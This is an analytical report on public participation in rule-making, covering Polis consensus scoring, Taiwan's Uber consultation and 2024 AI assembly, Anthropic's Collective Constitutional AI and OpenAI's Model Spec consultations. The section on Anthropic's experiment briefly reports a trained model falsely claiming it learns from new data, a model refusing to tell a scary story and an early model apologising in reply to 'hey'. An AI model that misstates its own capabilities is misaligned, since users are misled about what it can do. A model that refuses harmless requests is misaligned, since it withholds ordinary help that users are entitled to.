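| | Agreement in the group of 700 | Agreement in the group of 300 | Overall agreement | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement X | 95% | 20% | 72.5% | 0.19 |
| Statement Y | 72% | 68% | 70.8% | 0.49 |

X wins an ordinary vote with 72.5% (0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 20%), against 70.8% for Y (0.7 × 72% + 0.3 × 68%). Group-aware consensus instead multiplies the two groups' agreement rates, so Y wins easily, with 0.72 × 0.68 = 0.49 against 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19 for X. This is a form of bridging, and *“Coherent Mode” for the World’s Public Square* (Megill, Barry and Small, 2022) discusses it alongside the matrix factorisation that Twitter used for the same purpose in Birdwatch, now Community Notes.

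The formula ignores group size, so the group of 300 counts as much as the group of 700. If almost none of the 300 agree with a statement, its score will be close to zero whatever the majority thinks. This protects minorities, but it also rewards any faction distinctive enough to become its own group. The protection is also incomplete, because a statement with 100% agreement in one group and 50% in the other scores 0.50, which beats the 0.49 for a statement with 70% in both.

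The number of groups can also change which statement ranks higher. If statement A has 90% agreement in one group and 50% in the other, and statement B has 65% in both, A scores 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and B scores 0.65² = 0.42. If the algorithm then splits the second group into two halves with the same agreement rates as the original group, A falls to 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.23 and B to 0.65³ = 0.27. B now ranks higher, even though no votes have changed.

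The number of opinion groups that Polis reports depends partly on the order in which votes arrive, because Polis starts each calculation from the result of the previous one. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) recalculated the number of groups in 112 past conversations from the final votes alone and got a different number in 42 of them, usually a larger one. He does not claim that his numbers are better, but organisers should probably check whether a fresh calculation also gives three groups before they present "the three opinion groups" as a discovery about the public.

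### Uber, from the first statements to the taxi rules

The consultation asked whether UberX, Uber's private-car service, needed to follow the same laws as taxi and car rental companies. On 30 June 2015 a moderator entered the opening statements. Some described the voter, such as "I am a Taxi driver", and others proposed that Uber should pay local taxes or that its drivers should have insurance. Official voting began on 15 July, and the organisers invited taxi and Uber drivers and paid for Facebook posts to attract a wider range of participants.

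Moats and Tseng count 1,737 participants, 196 statements and 47,539 votes, or about 27 votes per participant. Other counts of participants range from "close to 2000" in the developers' paper to 3,000 in Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber*. Moderators removed statements they considered unclear, irrelevant or repetitive. After this moderation and the seven-vote rule, 98 statements and 1,238 people remained in the analysis.

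The algorithm found four opinion groups on the first day, three on the second and two on the third. The developers describe the last two groups as supporters and opponents of Uber. Moats and Tseng think this oversimplified the debate, since many statements had support in both groups and the opening question invited a yes-or-no answer. They also point out that the developers' own map looks like a single spectrum. But their alternative maps show only the "agree" votes, which they accept may hide some of the polarisation.

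The moderator also shaped the result. On the second day, several users complained at length that the transport ministry had failed to enforce the law against Uber. The moderator deleted these complaints, and Moats and Tseng believe the moderator probably wrote a shorter version. This version urged the government to suspend Uber's business and added that citizens did not have to express opinions on the matter, a point the deleted complaints had not made. It ended with more "disagree" votes than any other statement, but some voters may have been rejecting the added point.

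In Tang's account, each side wrote more moderate statements as the weeks went by. One group stopped attacking Uber and said instead that the ministry had a duty to fine every unlicensed driver. The other began to argue that Uber let drivers work for several fleets, and some taxi drivers switched to it. This account is plausible, but Tang helped run the process. The developers also acknowledged in 2021 that no study had examined how seeing the map affects people's behaviour. Most people may not stay long enough to be influenced. In the conversations that Gelauff studied, the typical first visit lasted about four minutes, and only 8.5% of participants are known to have come back, although login records were poor and the true share may be higher.

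By the end, some statements had nearly everyone's support. The most quoted one, with 95% support according to *We dream of a consensus-based politics* (2019), was that the government should use Uber's arrival to make taxis improve, so that drivers and riders would have the same quality of service.

Officials, Uber and taxi companies discussed the results on 27 August (transcript in archive.tw, 2015). Tang presented six joint recommendations, including fair regulation and a convincing way for Uber to pay tax, and acknowledged that some of them conflicted. The transport ministry replied that Uber was running a transport business because it set the prices, trained the drivers and sent them to customers. It added that Taiwan's cities already had too many taxis and that their drivers were poor. Uber's speaker picked out statements that both groups supported, including one saying that new trends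 called for new regulation. Both sides could find support in the same results, which is a weakness of consensus statements as instructions to a regulator.

Tang later summed up the consensus as demanding that Uber pay taxes, display its registration and provide proof of insurance, and said that UberX had not yet done so. The dispute continued, and in November 2016 Uber appealed to President Tsai Ing-wen to let the people decide whether it could stay (Toh, 2016, *Uber Says Taiwan Should Let the People Decide Whether It Can Stay*). In March 2019 Uber was still asking the transport ministry to reconsider changes to car rental and taxi rules.

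Uber eventually became a registered taxi fleet, and Tang says it never charges less than the metered fare. The law also changed for taxis, which no longer have to be yellow and can charge more when demand is high. Rural cooperatives can use the same rules to run app-based services.

Moats and Tseng credit the consultation with leading the ministry to revise several clauses. The final rules fit the most popular statement well, since taxis gained much of what had made Uber attractive, but they also fit what the ministry wanted before it had to act. At the August meeting, its official already treated Uber as a taxi business and mentioned plans for a higher grade of taxi. The consultation may have made these reforms easier to pass or pushed the ministry to go further, but the record doesn't show that it changed the ministry's mind.

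### The 2024 assembly and the fraud law

Anyone who heard about the Uber consultation could join it, so its participants may have differed from the public in ways that clustering cannot correct. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Trailblazers of digital participation* notes that vTaiwan favours educated people who are comfortable with technology. In an exchange recorded on archive.tw, Tang was asked about drivers and replied that 97 or 98% of people had mobile phones, so requiring them to take part online caused less of a representation problem. That answers the objection that some people could not take part, but drivers who had phones and no interest in arguing about regulation were still missing.

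Sortition is a better answer, and Taiwan tried it in March 2024. The Ministry of Digital Affairs, which Tang then led, commissioned an online assembly on using AI to protect the integrity of information. The organisers texted 200,000 random mobile numbers and received 1,760 valid responses, according to Participedia. On 23 March, 447 people met by video for an afternoon in 44 small groups. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab supplied the meeting software and helped run the event. The topics included whether to prefer stronger self-regulation by large platforms or more government oversight, according to the Lab's *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*.

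Tang says that the organisers chose the 447 participants to match the population by gender, education, residence and occupation. That corrects for some kinds of self-selection, but fewer than 1% of the phone numbers texted produced a valid response, and people who answer a government text message about AI may differ from the public in ways unrelated to those categories. Twelve of the 44 groups consisted of digital practitioners. Expert groups can be useful, but including so many meant that the assembly was not a plain sample of the public.

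Later that year Taiwan adopted the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act. Melbourne Asia Review's *How Taiwan is trying to defend its democracy from mis/disinformation* reports that the law imposes large fines on social media platforms that fail to remove verifiably fake and misleading content, such as a fabricated video of a celebrity recommending a product. Tang attributes the law to the assembly, saying that more than 85% of the participants were happy with a package of three ideas, the others could live with it, and "so, it became law". Tang also cites official figures that put the drop in investment scams using deepfakes at more than 94% in 2025.

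The timing fits, but a law against fraudulent advertising was likely to come even without the assembly. *Taiwan Counters FIMI* (Yu, 2024), a report on the country's response to foreign information manipulation, finds that the government and parliament had made fraud a priority since 2022, two years before the assembly met. The assembly could still have affected the law's contents or made it safer for politicians to stand up to the platforms. The best evidence for this would be a provision that entered the draft only after the participants had asked for it, but Tang's account does not include one. If the figure is right, the fall in scams is evidence that the fines worked, but it does not show whether the idea for them came from the assembly.

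### Bland agreement

Another common complaint is that a search for consensus finds statements that nobody would bother to oppose. Tang began presenting the Uber results by reporting that everyone thought technology and law should advance with the times and that safety was most important, which gives a regulator little to act on. *Probably Approximately Consensus* (2026) proposes looking for high approval on the parts of a discussion that matter most, since points with widespread approval can be less relevant. Polis has no measure of importance, although its developers wrote in 2021 that they would look at adding one.

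They can fairly reply that both groups in the Uber case also supported compulsory liability insurance, which a ministry can write into a rule. The developers found that wording often decided whether people agreed. For example, opponents of Uber rejected the claim that taxi drivers have bad manners but accepted that the taxi service could improve. A large part of drafting any law is finding a version that both sides can accept, though this may only postpone the argument about details.

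The software itself may have made the problem worse since then. In 2015 Polis showed statements without favouring popular ones, but from 2018 its designers wanted some statements to appear more often than others. The chance of seeing a statement is proportional to

$$\left[(1-p)\,(1+E)\,a\,\left(1 + 8 \cdot 2^{-S/5}\right)\right]^2$$

where *a* and *p* are the smoothed rates of agreeing and passing, *S* is the number of votes so far, and *E* measures how strongly the statement separates people on the map. The last factor gives new statements a chance to be seen. The formula rewards agreement and has no equivalent reward for disagreement. After ten votes, a statement that everyone supports has *a* = 11/12 and one that everyone opposes has *a* = 1/12. The first is therefore 11² = 121 times as likely to appear next if the two are otherwise equal.

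Gelauff found that a bug had switched this preference off between March 2025 and July 2026. Across his 119 conversations, about 82% of the statements with at least ten votes drew more agreement than disagreement. He could not tell how much of this was due to the formula, because people may prefer to write things that others will like. Comparing conversations from before and during the bug would be a good way to find out.

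### Whether anyone has to act

Bertelsmann Stiftung points out that the government can decline to discuss an issue on vTaiwan at all. This matters more than any flaw in the clustering. The promise to explain each refusal applies only after a ministry has agreed to take part, so a minister who expects an unwelcome answer can avoid the question by not taking part.

vTaiwan has also become less central than its reputation implies. Bertelsmann Stiftung reports that it now serves mainly for digital policy, partly because its many stages demand so much of participants, and that it has never settled how formal its rules should be. Polis itself became part of Join, a participation platform run by the government, to which half of Taiwan's citizens had subscribed by the time of the developers' 2021 paper. In that sense the method outgrew the volunteer process. The Computational Democracy Project, which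 maintains Polis, also describes the concentration on digital issues as a deliberate strategy. That is reasonable for online alcohol sales, where the people affected are already online, but it gives little reason to expect the same process to work for pensions or defence.

The largest recent test outside Taiwan took place in Bowling Green, Kentucky, where Warren County officials wanted to plan for 2050. Traditional public hearings had attracted the same small group of people, according to the National Civic League's *2026 All-America City Finalist*. The county worked with Jigsaw, a unit of Google, on a month-long Polis conversation called "What Could BG Be?". Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026) reports that nearly 8,000 residents contributed about 4,000 ideas and more than a million votes.

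That is about 125 votes per person, far more than in a typical Polis conversation. But if all 4,000 ideas were open to voting, the average resident voted on only about 3% of them, and any map of opinion would rest mostly on the averages Polis substitutes for missing votes. Totals for single ideas are more reliable, since each received about 250 votes on average. Redeveloping the riverfront had over 80% support, and the county's chief executive, Doug Gorman, told Bowling Green Daily News, in *What Could BG Be?*, that it was "gratifying" to see so much consensus on the larger ideas. But residents could agree with an idea without giving anything up, so the vote does not measure how many would forgo a road or pay higher taxes for a new riverfront.

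The organisers published their findings in April 2025. That month, MIT Technology Review wrote in *A small US city experiments with AI* (2025) that the real test was whether the government would act on them. A year later the county had a strategic plan with recommended priorities, and planners were preparing to use the results in its 2027 comprehensive plan. This is more than most online surveys achieve. But planners must first sort thousands of short statements into the categories of a legal planning document, and officials then choose which recommendations to fund.

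## Anthropic's experiment with a publicly written constitution

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and CIP asked about 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow, then trained a model on the answers. The experiment, called Collective Constitutional AI, tested whether the public could write an *AI constitution*, a set of written principles that developers use to train an AI model's behaviour. Anthropic's staff had written the constitution for its own model, Claude. In Taiwan and Kentucky, officials had to decide what to do with a list of popular statements, but here developers could use the list directly to train a model.

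*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) gives the full account. Anthropic's earlier post of the same name (2023) lists the team's judgement calls with unusual candour. Two researchers from each organisation led the work, so the people who invented the method were also the first to test it.

### How a principle trains a model

Developers often train a chatbot by asking people which of two responses they prefer. Constitutional training gives much of this work to another AI model. The chatbot writes two responses to a prompt, and a grader model picks the one that better fits a principle, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". The developer uses many such choices to train a third model to score responses, then trains the chatbot to write responses that score highly. In this experiment, Anthropic still used human ratings to train the models to be helpful,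 and used the constitution mainly to train them to avoid harm.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the public can understand and debate a written list of principles more easily than the opaque choices of hired raters. Researchers can also experiment with a list easily, because they can replace it without changing the rest of the training.

### From 1,127 submissions to 75 principles

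The survey company PureSpectrum recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and region, but its tools didn't allow matching by race. The researchers admitted only people who were familiar with generative AI. According to the appendix of *Collective Constitutional AI*, participants had to have discussed it with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. According to the main text, either was enough.

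Huang and colleagues assumed that this filter would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But the filter required people to have both read about AI and discussed it, so it probably excluded far more than the other 42%. They had added the filter because their trial runs produced gibberish, such as a submission that began, "The first time you have a chance at the top is the second one". This looks more like spam than ignorance of AI, and an attention check might have caught it without excluding people who don't follow technology news.

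Participants voted on statements in Polis and could add their own after casting at least 30 votes. The researchers wrote 21 "seed" statements as examples of usable statements, basing seven of them on Anthropic's existing constitution. They think it unlikely that the seeds affected the outcome much, because participants soon added many more statements. However, at least nine of the 21 seeds appear in the final constitution in nearly the same words, including rules against threats and against endorsing torture. Five of those nine came from Anthropic's constitution. Participants did vote for these statements, but the seeds were available to vote on before any that participants wrote.

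Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. (Anthropic gives the average as 34, perhaps because it counted people whom it later excluded.) CIP alone moderated the statements and kept 275. It removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks, and anything it considered irrelevant or technically impossible. For example, it removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to report anything. It also removed a proposal to keep people with criminal records from using AI. The public could therefore influence how the chatbot talked, but not who could use it or what the company connected it to.

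Polis sorted the participants into two opinion groups. The published chart shows 708 people in one and 386 in the other, a total of 1,094 that probably includes participants whom the researchers later removed as invalid. The researchers then ranked the statements by group-aware consensus, the Polis score that is highest for statements every group agrees with, and took them from the top until they had 95 separate ideas. They chose 95 to match the number in Anthropic's constitution, because they feared that a document of a different size might disrupt the training.

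This choice put the cut-off at a score of 0.723, about what a statement gets if 85% of each group agrees with it (0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225). The median score was 0.70, so many statements were probably close to the cut-off. If the votes were spread evenly, a typical statement received about 139 votes, including 49 from the smaller group. One changed vote in that group would change the group's agreement rate by two percentage points, which could be enough to decide whether a statement entered the constitution.

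*Alignment as Jurisprudence* cautions that the process involves a kind of majority rule, but in one way its requirements were much stricter. A group's agreement rate cannot exceed 100%, so a statement needed at least 72.3% support in both groups to reach 0.723. About 107 members of the smaller group, or a tenth of all participants, could therefore block a statement. But this protected only people who voted alike often enough to form an opinion group, so disabled participants, for example, were not protected unless they formed one.

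The high threshold also removed the hardest questions. Participants voted on one statement that AI should put the common good before individual liberty and another that it should do the reverse. Neither had enough support in both groups to enter the constitution. Seven of the eight seed statements that the researchers had marked as potentially controversial, including those on free speech and marginalised communities, have no close counterpart in the final text. A chatbot still gets questions on which these values conflict, and its other training determines how it answers them.

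Huang and colleagues take the broad agreement as a sign that public participation might overcome partisan divides. This seems too hopeful, because people can easily agree that a chatbot should be fair. The researchers acknowledge that people may agree on a principle but disagree about how to apply it, and they suggest showing participants examples of a model's behaviour. OpenAI later did this in a survey about its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave.

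### Turning statements into instructions

The surviving statements still needed editing. For example, the researchers had written the seed statement "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", and participants added "AI should not encourage racism" and a statement against discrimination by race or sexual preference. Three researchers worked separately to merge such statements, then discussed and resolved their differences. They combined these three statements into one sentence and reworded it as an instruction to the grader, which had to choose the response that "least encourages racism or sexism" and that best met the other two demands.

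Merging statements reduced the weight of popular ideas; ten statements about bias and objectivity, for example, became four. The researchers did not want an idea to count for more only because several people had submitted it without seeing each other's versions. But Anthropic's own constitution repeats ideas freely, using the word "harmless" six times. If training uses every principle equally often, repetition adds emphasis, and only Anthropic's constitution kept that emphasis. The team debated whether to merge statements and remained unsure that doing so was right.

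The rewording could also change a statement's meaning. A person who wants an AI to learn from its mistakes is describing how the system should work. But the grader only compares pieces of text, so the principle became a preference for the response that "most indicates learning from mistakes and improvement". When the researchers asked the model trained on the public's constitution whether it could learn new things, it replied "Absolutely!" and claimed to get smarter with more data. The model trained on Anthropic's constitution correctly answered that it did not learn from new experiences. The public's constitution also included several principles calling for honesty, but the researchers had left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

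Another principle favours the response that is "least scary". Whoever proposed it may have wanted an AI that doesn't frighten people, but the model refused to tell a scary story.

### What changed in the model

The final public constitution had 75 principles and Anthropic's had 58. The researchers compared them by hand and found that about half the concepts overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and access for disabled people, and it described good behaviour more often than it prohibited bad behaviour. Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023) took the 50% overlap as a sign of how much Silicon Valley differs from everyone else.

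The number is weaker evidence of disagreement than this suggests, because the public did not necessarily reject the principles missing from its constitution. For instance, Anthropic's constitution favours responses suitable for children, but no seed statement raised this idea. The evidence is stronger where participants did vote on an idea. One seed statement said that AI should not act as if it is giving official medical or legal advice. The public's constitution has no such principle, while Anthropic's has three on professional advice.

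To test the effect of the text, Anthropic trained two models that differed only in their constitution, which Huang and colleagues call the Public model and the Standard model. The engineers still had to make decisions that neither constitution covered. An early version responded to "hey" by apologising for its previous "inappropriate and harmful" responses, so the team gave the harmlessness data less weight. The participants had no say in how much helpfulness to give up for caution, which is one of the main value judgements in designing a chatbot.

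Anthropic also trained both models on the same prompts, which it calls "likely a mistake". Some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to any of the prompts, in which case the training could hardly have taught those principles.

| Test | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
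| Helpfulness, rated by people | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| "Harmfulness" or harmlessness, rated by people | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The first two rows show that the public's principles did not make the model noticeably less capable. The last two rows give Elo scores, which turn wins and losses into ratings, as in chess. Raters talked to two models at once and chose the response they preferred. An existing model, Claude Instant 1.2, had a fixed score of zero.

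The published accounts of the last row contradict each other. The paper's table labels it "Harmfulness", which would make the Standard model the more harmful one. The paper's text calls the same numbers harmlessness scores, describes the difference as "only just statistically significant", and then concludes that people found the Standard model slightly more *helpful*. Anthropic's earlier post reports no significant difference. Most likely, the table is mislabeled, "helpful" is a slip for "harmless", and raters found the Standard model slightly less harmful. The difference is small, since a gap of 22 points means that raters would prefer one model about 53% of the time.

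The clearest improvement was on a test of social bias called BBQ. Its questions can't be answered from the information given, such as which of two people, one old and one young, is bad with computers. A biased model answers with the stereotype. The Public model had lower bias scores on all nine dimensions, which included age, race, religion and disability. This would happen by chance only once in 512 tries if the nine differences were independent, but they probably aren't, because they all come from one pair of models. Anthropic describes the difference as clear but small. A model trained to stick to facts may also be more likely to answer that it can't tell, which is the right answer on this test.

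The researchers gave both models questions from opinion surveys and compared their answers with those of Americans in political groups ranging from very conservative to very liberal. The Public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every group. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. If so, the lower score is hardly a failure, because people who ask for an impartial chatbot don't necessarily want one that shares their politics.

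The Public model was more forthcoming on factual controversies. When asked whether the Moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the Standard model refused to answer. The researchers designed such prompts to bring out differences between the models, so these examples don't show how often the two differed in ordinary use.

None of the tests measured how closely the Public model followed the public's principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had yet to investigate how closely a model trained this way follows specific principles in its constitution. The experiment therefore shows that public input changed the model, but provides only partial evidence that the model changed in the way the public wanted.

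These results are dated, because the two models were the size of Claude Instant, a small model from 2023, and Anthropic has released several generations since. A test of current models might find a larger difference or none, but the problems of choosing participants, setting a cut-off and rewording statements would remain.

### The 2026 constitution

The instructions told participants that they would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab". They mostly helped train a research model, but when Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it added a principle on respect for disability rights and credited the experiment for it. This supports the argument in Anthropic's policy memo on the project that public input can reveal blind spots in a model's design.

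In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a much longer document. *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) presents it as a description of Claude's values and of "the kind of entity we would like Claude to be". Willison (2026) says it is over 35,000 tokens long, where tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model processes. The document mostly explains reasons, because Anthropic hopes that a model that understands them will handle new situations better. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that it also has a few fixed prohibitions, such as one on helping to make biological weapons, and that Anthropic uses it to rank responses and generate training data.

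The 2023 method would be hard to apply to such a document. Voters can remove one item from a list and leave the rest usable, but the parts of an explanation have to fit together. Majorities can accept each of several reasons and still reject the conclusion that follows from them, a problem known as the discursive dilemma. The public could more easily choose between complete drafts, or vote on difficult cases and have the drafters explain the results.

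Anthropic got outside advice on the document. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) thank external reviewers in *Claude's Constitution* and list several Claude models among the authors. Willison found fifteen outside names in the acknowledgements, including two Catholic clergymen. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* reports that the advisers included experts in law, psychology and philosophy. Such advisers may notice problems that a thousand survey participants would miss. But Anthropic chose them, and nothing suggests it had to follow their advice.

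Anthropic also wrote that it hoped an external community would arise to critique documents like this one. In *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues responded by recommending that Anthropic base the constitution's undefined ethical terms on human rights law. Outsiders can easily make such proposals, but it isn't clear how one would be adopted. Although Anthropic expects to revise the constitution, thezvi points out in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that the document doesn't specify who is in charge of changes or who has to approve them.

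### Abiri's charge

In the sharpest criticism, *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, law professor Gilad Abiri (2026) argues that Anthropic had shown that the public could help write a constitution, and that the results were different and in some respects better. Anthropic then published a 79-page constitution that doesn't mention the experiment and, in his view, includes none of its lessons. Abiri praises the document's seriousness and doesn't accuse the company of bad faith, but he objects that publishing its principles doesn't give Anthropic the authority to choose them for everyone else.

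Abiri relies too heavily on the experiment's results. He presents the 50% overlap as 50% divergence, and mentions the lower bias but not the weaker match with political opinion or the confused harmlessness ratings. He also doesn't compare the 2026 text with the public's principles one by one, which he would need to do to show that it contains none of them.

His main argument doesn't depend on these results. If people have a claim to a say in the rules of a technology that affects them, they would have it even if the public's model had scored worse. But the same argument is also a reason not to treat the 2023 constitution as the public's verdict. Claude has users in dozens of countries, and 1,002 Americans who followed AI news had no authority to speak for them. Huang and colleagues avoid claiming that their participants represent the will of the US public.

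Abiri calls the underlying problem a "political community deficit", meaning that no democratic body has the authority to decide which principles govern AI. His remedy, *Public Constitutional AI*, would have the public take part directly in drafting the constitutions used in training. He also raises the possibility of public bodies that interpret the principles through concrete cases, and of rules that require developers to train *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, on the resulting constitution. Such rules would make a public constitution binding, which the 2023 experiment did not do.

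A binding constitution would also need to cover the right models. Anthropic's applies to its general-access models, and the company told *Time* that models it supplies to the US military would not necessarily be trained on it. In February 2026, by Abiri's account, the Department of Defense demanded access to Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but it relied on its contract because the constitution didn't apply. The department then designated the company a supply chain risk.

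Abiri concludes that such decisions belong to legislatures and the public, not to one company's chief executive. The episode also suggests a problem with his own proposal, because a government that punishes a company for limiting military use might not reliably uphold a constitution that contains similar limits. Public Constitutional AI would probably need courts or an independent regulator that could enforce the text against both the government and companies.

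### Proposals and consultations since

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) offers a more detailed plan that relies on government purchasing. A council of 100 people, chosen by lottery for two-year terms, would study AI for three months and then select three constitutions. AI companies, universities, research groups and any member of the public who collected 100,000 signatures could submit candidates. A federal agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would test how models trained on each candidate behave. Companies could ignore the council's choices, but they would lose access to federal contracts that require one of the approved constitutions.

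Asking the council to choose between finished documents avoids having to assemble a coherent text from separate votes, but it gives a lot of influence to whoever writes those documents. Experts from government and industry would prepare the council's training materials, so its members could share the blind spots of the companies they are meant to oversee. Critics of the industry should prepare some of the materials.

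Anthropic does not appear to have offered the public another vote on its constitution, though it has consulted people in other ways. In Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), its co-founder Daniela Amodei writes that the company asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI. According to Reuters' *Anthropic says AI labs need coordinated plan to halt development* (2026), it also planned discussions with policymakers, researchers, civil society groups and other AI companies about managing the risks of AI and coordinating between developers. The latest entries in Anthropic's *Announcements*, which run to 10 November 2026, concern its stock market listing, new models and scientific partnerships.

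The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) called the experiment a success in *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* and hoped that communities would train their own models this way. That is difficult, since Anthropic's researchers doubted that they could have trained their model without close help from the inventors of constitutional training. A community without such help can write a constitution, but it still needs an AI company to train a model on it.

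## Worldwide consultations on how AI should behave

OpenAI and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) have asked people in many countries how AI models should behave. OpenAI trains its own models, so it can act on the answers itself. CIP has reached more people, but it has to persuade companies and governments to use what it finds. Anthropic consulted only Americans in its earlier experiment with a publicly written constitution.

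### Ten grants for democratic methods

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) and OpenAI worked together in 2023, when CIP asked the public which risks from AI mattered most. *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* calls OpenAI a "committed audience" for the exercise. According to the Citizens Foundation (2023), the exercise's recommendations included monitoring the effects of models after release and testing for overreliance on them. Six participants then discussed the results with OpenAI. In its response, OpenAI said that it had sent the poll to some ChatGPT users, attended the discussion and considered the findings in its wider work on public input, none of which required it to change anything.

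In May 2023 OpenAI also announced a programme to fund democratic ways of deciding the rules for AI systems. A committee of employees and outside experts chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants, and each team received $100,000. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) describes what the teams built.

Several teams tried to record more than yes-or-no answers. Democratic Fine-Tuning built a chatbot that took people through scenarios and wrote "value cards" for them to check. Case Law held workshops in which experts set out the considerations that mattered in particular cases. Inclusive.AI gave each person voting tokens to spread across statements to show how strongly they felt. Generative Social Choice used mathematics to pick a few positions that together covered the range of opinion.

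Collective Dialogues, Energize.AI and Recursive Public looked for policies that opposing groups would both strongly support. Deliberation at Scale held discussions of AI policy. Rappler ran online and in-person focus groups in the Philippines. Ubuntu-AI built a platform that pays African creatives who contribute their designs to machine learning.

Many of the teams found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. People may have been learning, or they may have answered without much thought. Either way, a company should be wary of basing a lasting rule on one survey.

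Recruitment was another problem. Some teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI than others, and that optimists were more likely to approve of how models behaved. Rappler's team had trouble transcribing discussions in Tagalog and other Philippine languages because speech recognition worked poorly for those languages.

Every Collective Dialogues session included a few people who thought it wrong to stop an AI assistant from answering certain questions, whatever the reason. They lost every majority vote on the matter. The team designed its process to find proposals with support across such divides, and every guideline it produced with US participants had over 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents, even on vaccine information. But the people who objected on principle could still be among those who did not support a guideline.

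In January 2024, OpenAI said it was forming a "Collective Alignment" team to collect public input and build it into its models. OpenAI had run pilot studies with around 1,000 people by February 2025, when it published *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). A survey that August best shows what the company does with the answers.

### How a thousand people's rankings reached the Model Spec

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the US. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. OpenAI didn't ask them to read its published rules, the Model Spec.

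Each prompt came with four responses. Three reflected different opinions about what a good answer would be, and the fourth came from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Participants ranked the four, explained their ranking, rated criteria that OpenAI had written, and could add their own.

This avoids a weakness of Anthropic's experiment, where people voted on general principles but could still disagree about how to apply them. But since nobody voted on the Spec itself, OpenAI had to infer what participants would have thought of it.

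It did this with a "Model Spec Ranker", a reasoning model that ranked the same four responses by how well they followed the Spec. When GPT-5 Thinking was the ranker, people agreed with it about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

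The 80% is less impressive than it sounds. If it measures how often the person and the ranker put a pair of responses in the same order, random rankings would reach 50%. OpenAI had also trained the ranker on data about human preferences, so it might agree with people fairly often even without the Spec. Running the ranker without the Spec would show how much the Spec contributes.

OpenAI then used two methods to turn the biggest disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. In the automated method, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements and drafted changes, and OpenAI kept those that brought the ranker's choices closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read participants' rankings and explanations and drafted changes, and a model checked whether the explanations supported them. The researcher could pick up points that the automated method missed, such as participants'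 concern about indirect signs of suicidal intent, but would not be able to read the answers of a much larger group.

OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, deferring others and setting others aside. One adopted change concerned political persuasion. According to *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by the AI consultancy OwnYourAI, the old text allowed "general" persuasive political content, while the new text allows such content for a broad or unspecified audience, whatever the topic, politician or party. Both versions forbid exploiting the characteristics of particular people or groups to manipulate them.

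OpenAI did not adopt two popular requests. Many participants wanted more political content tailored to its audience, which OpenAI refused because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. A large share also supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI already intended to allow this, but deferred the change to do more work on safeguards first. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports the same three outcomes.

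None of these three decisions changed a position OpenAI already held. The adopted change clarified an existing rule, the refusal kept one in place, and the deferral delayed something OpenAI had planned. The survey can still be useful, since unclear rules cause real trouble, but it is weak evidence that the public can change OpenAI's positions.

OpenAI had a good reason for its refusal. The danger lies in sending millions of persuasive letters, each written for its reader, but participants compared possible responses to one user's request, and one letter to one voter looks harmless. OpenAI's *Political campaigning restrictions* now prohibit individualised campaign messages for distribution, even if a person checks each one. However, participants could have considered this danger if OpenAI had explained it and given them time to discuss it.

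OpenAI also said in the 2025 survey report that it was less likely to adopt changes based on public input when they affected rules with more authority. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which users and developers cannot override, from defaults, which they can. The public therefore has the least influence over the rules that people cannot change for themselves. Many of these hard rules concern catastrophic risks, where expertise matters most, but how much freedom to give up for safety is partly a question of values.

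OpenAI's staff make the final decisions about the Spec, and the public can comment but not vote. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and a group drawn from several departments approves it. OpenAI says that many changes since the first version came from public feedback, including its efforts to gather democratic input.

### From a participant's comment to a score

OpenAI returned to the survey data in January 2026. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) used participants' criteria to build scoring guides, or *rubrics*, for 986 prompts. About 17 people had reviewed each prompt.

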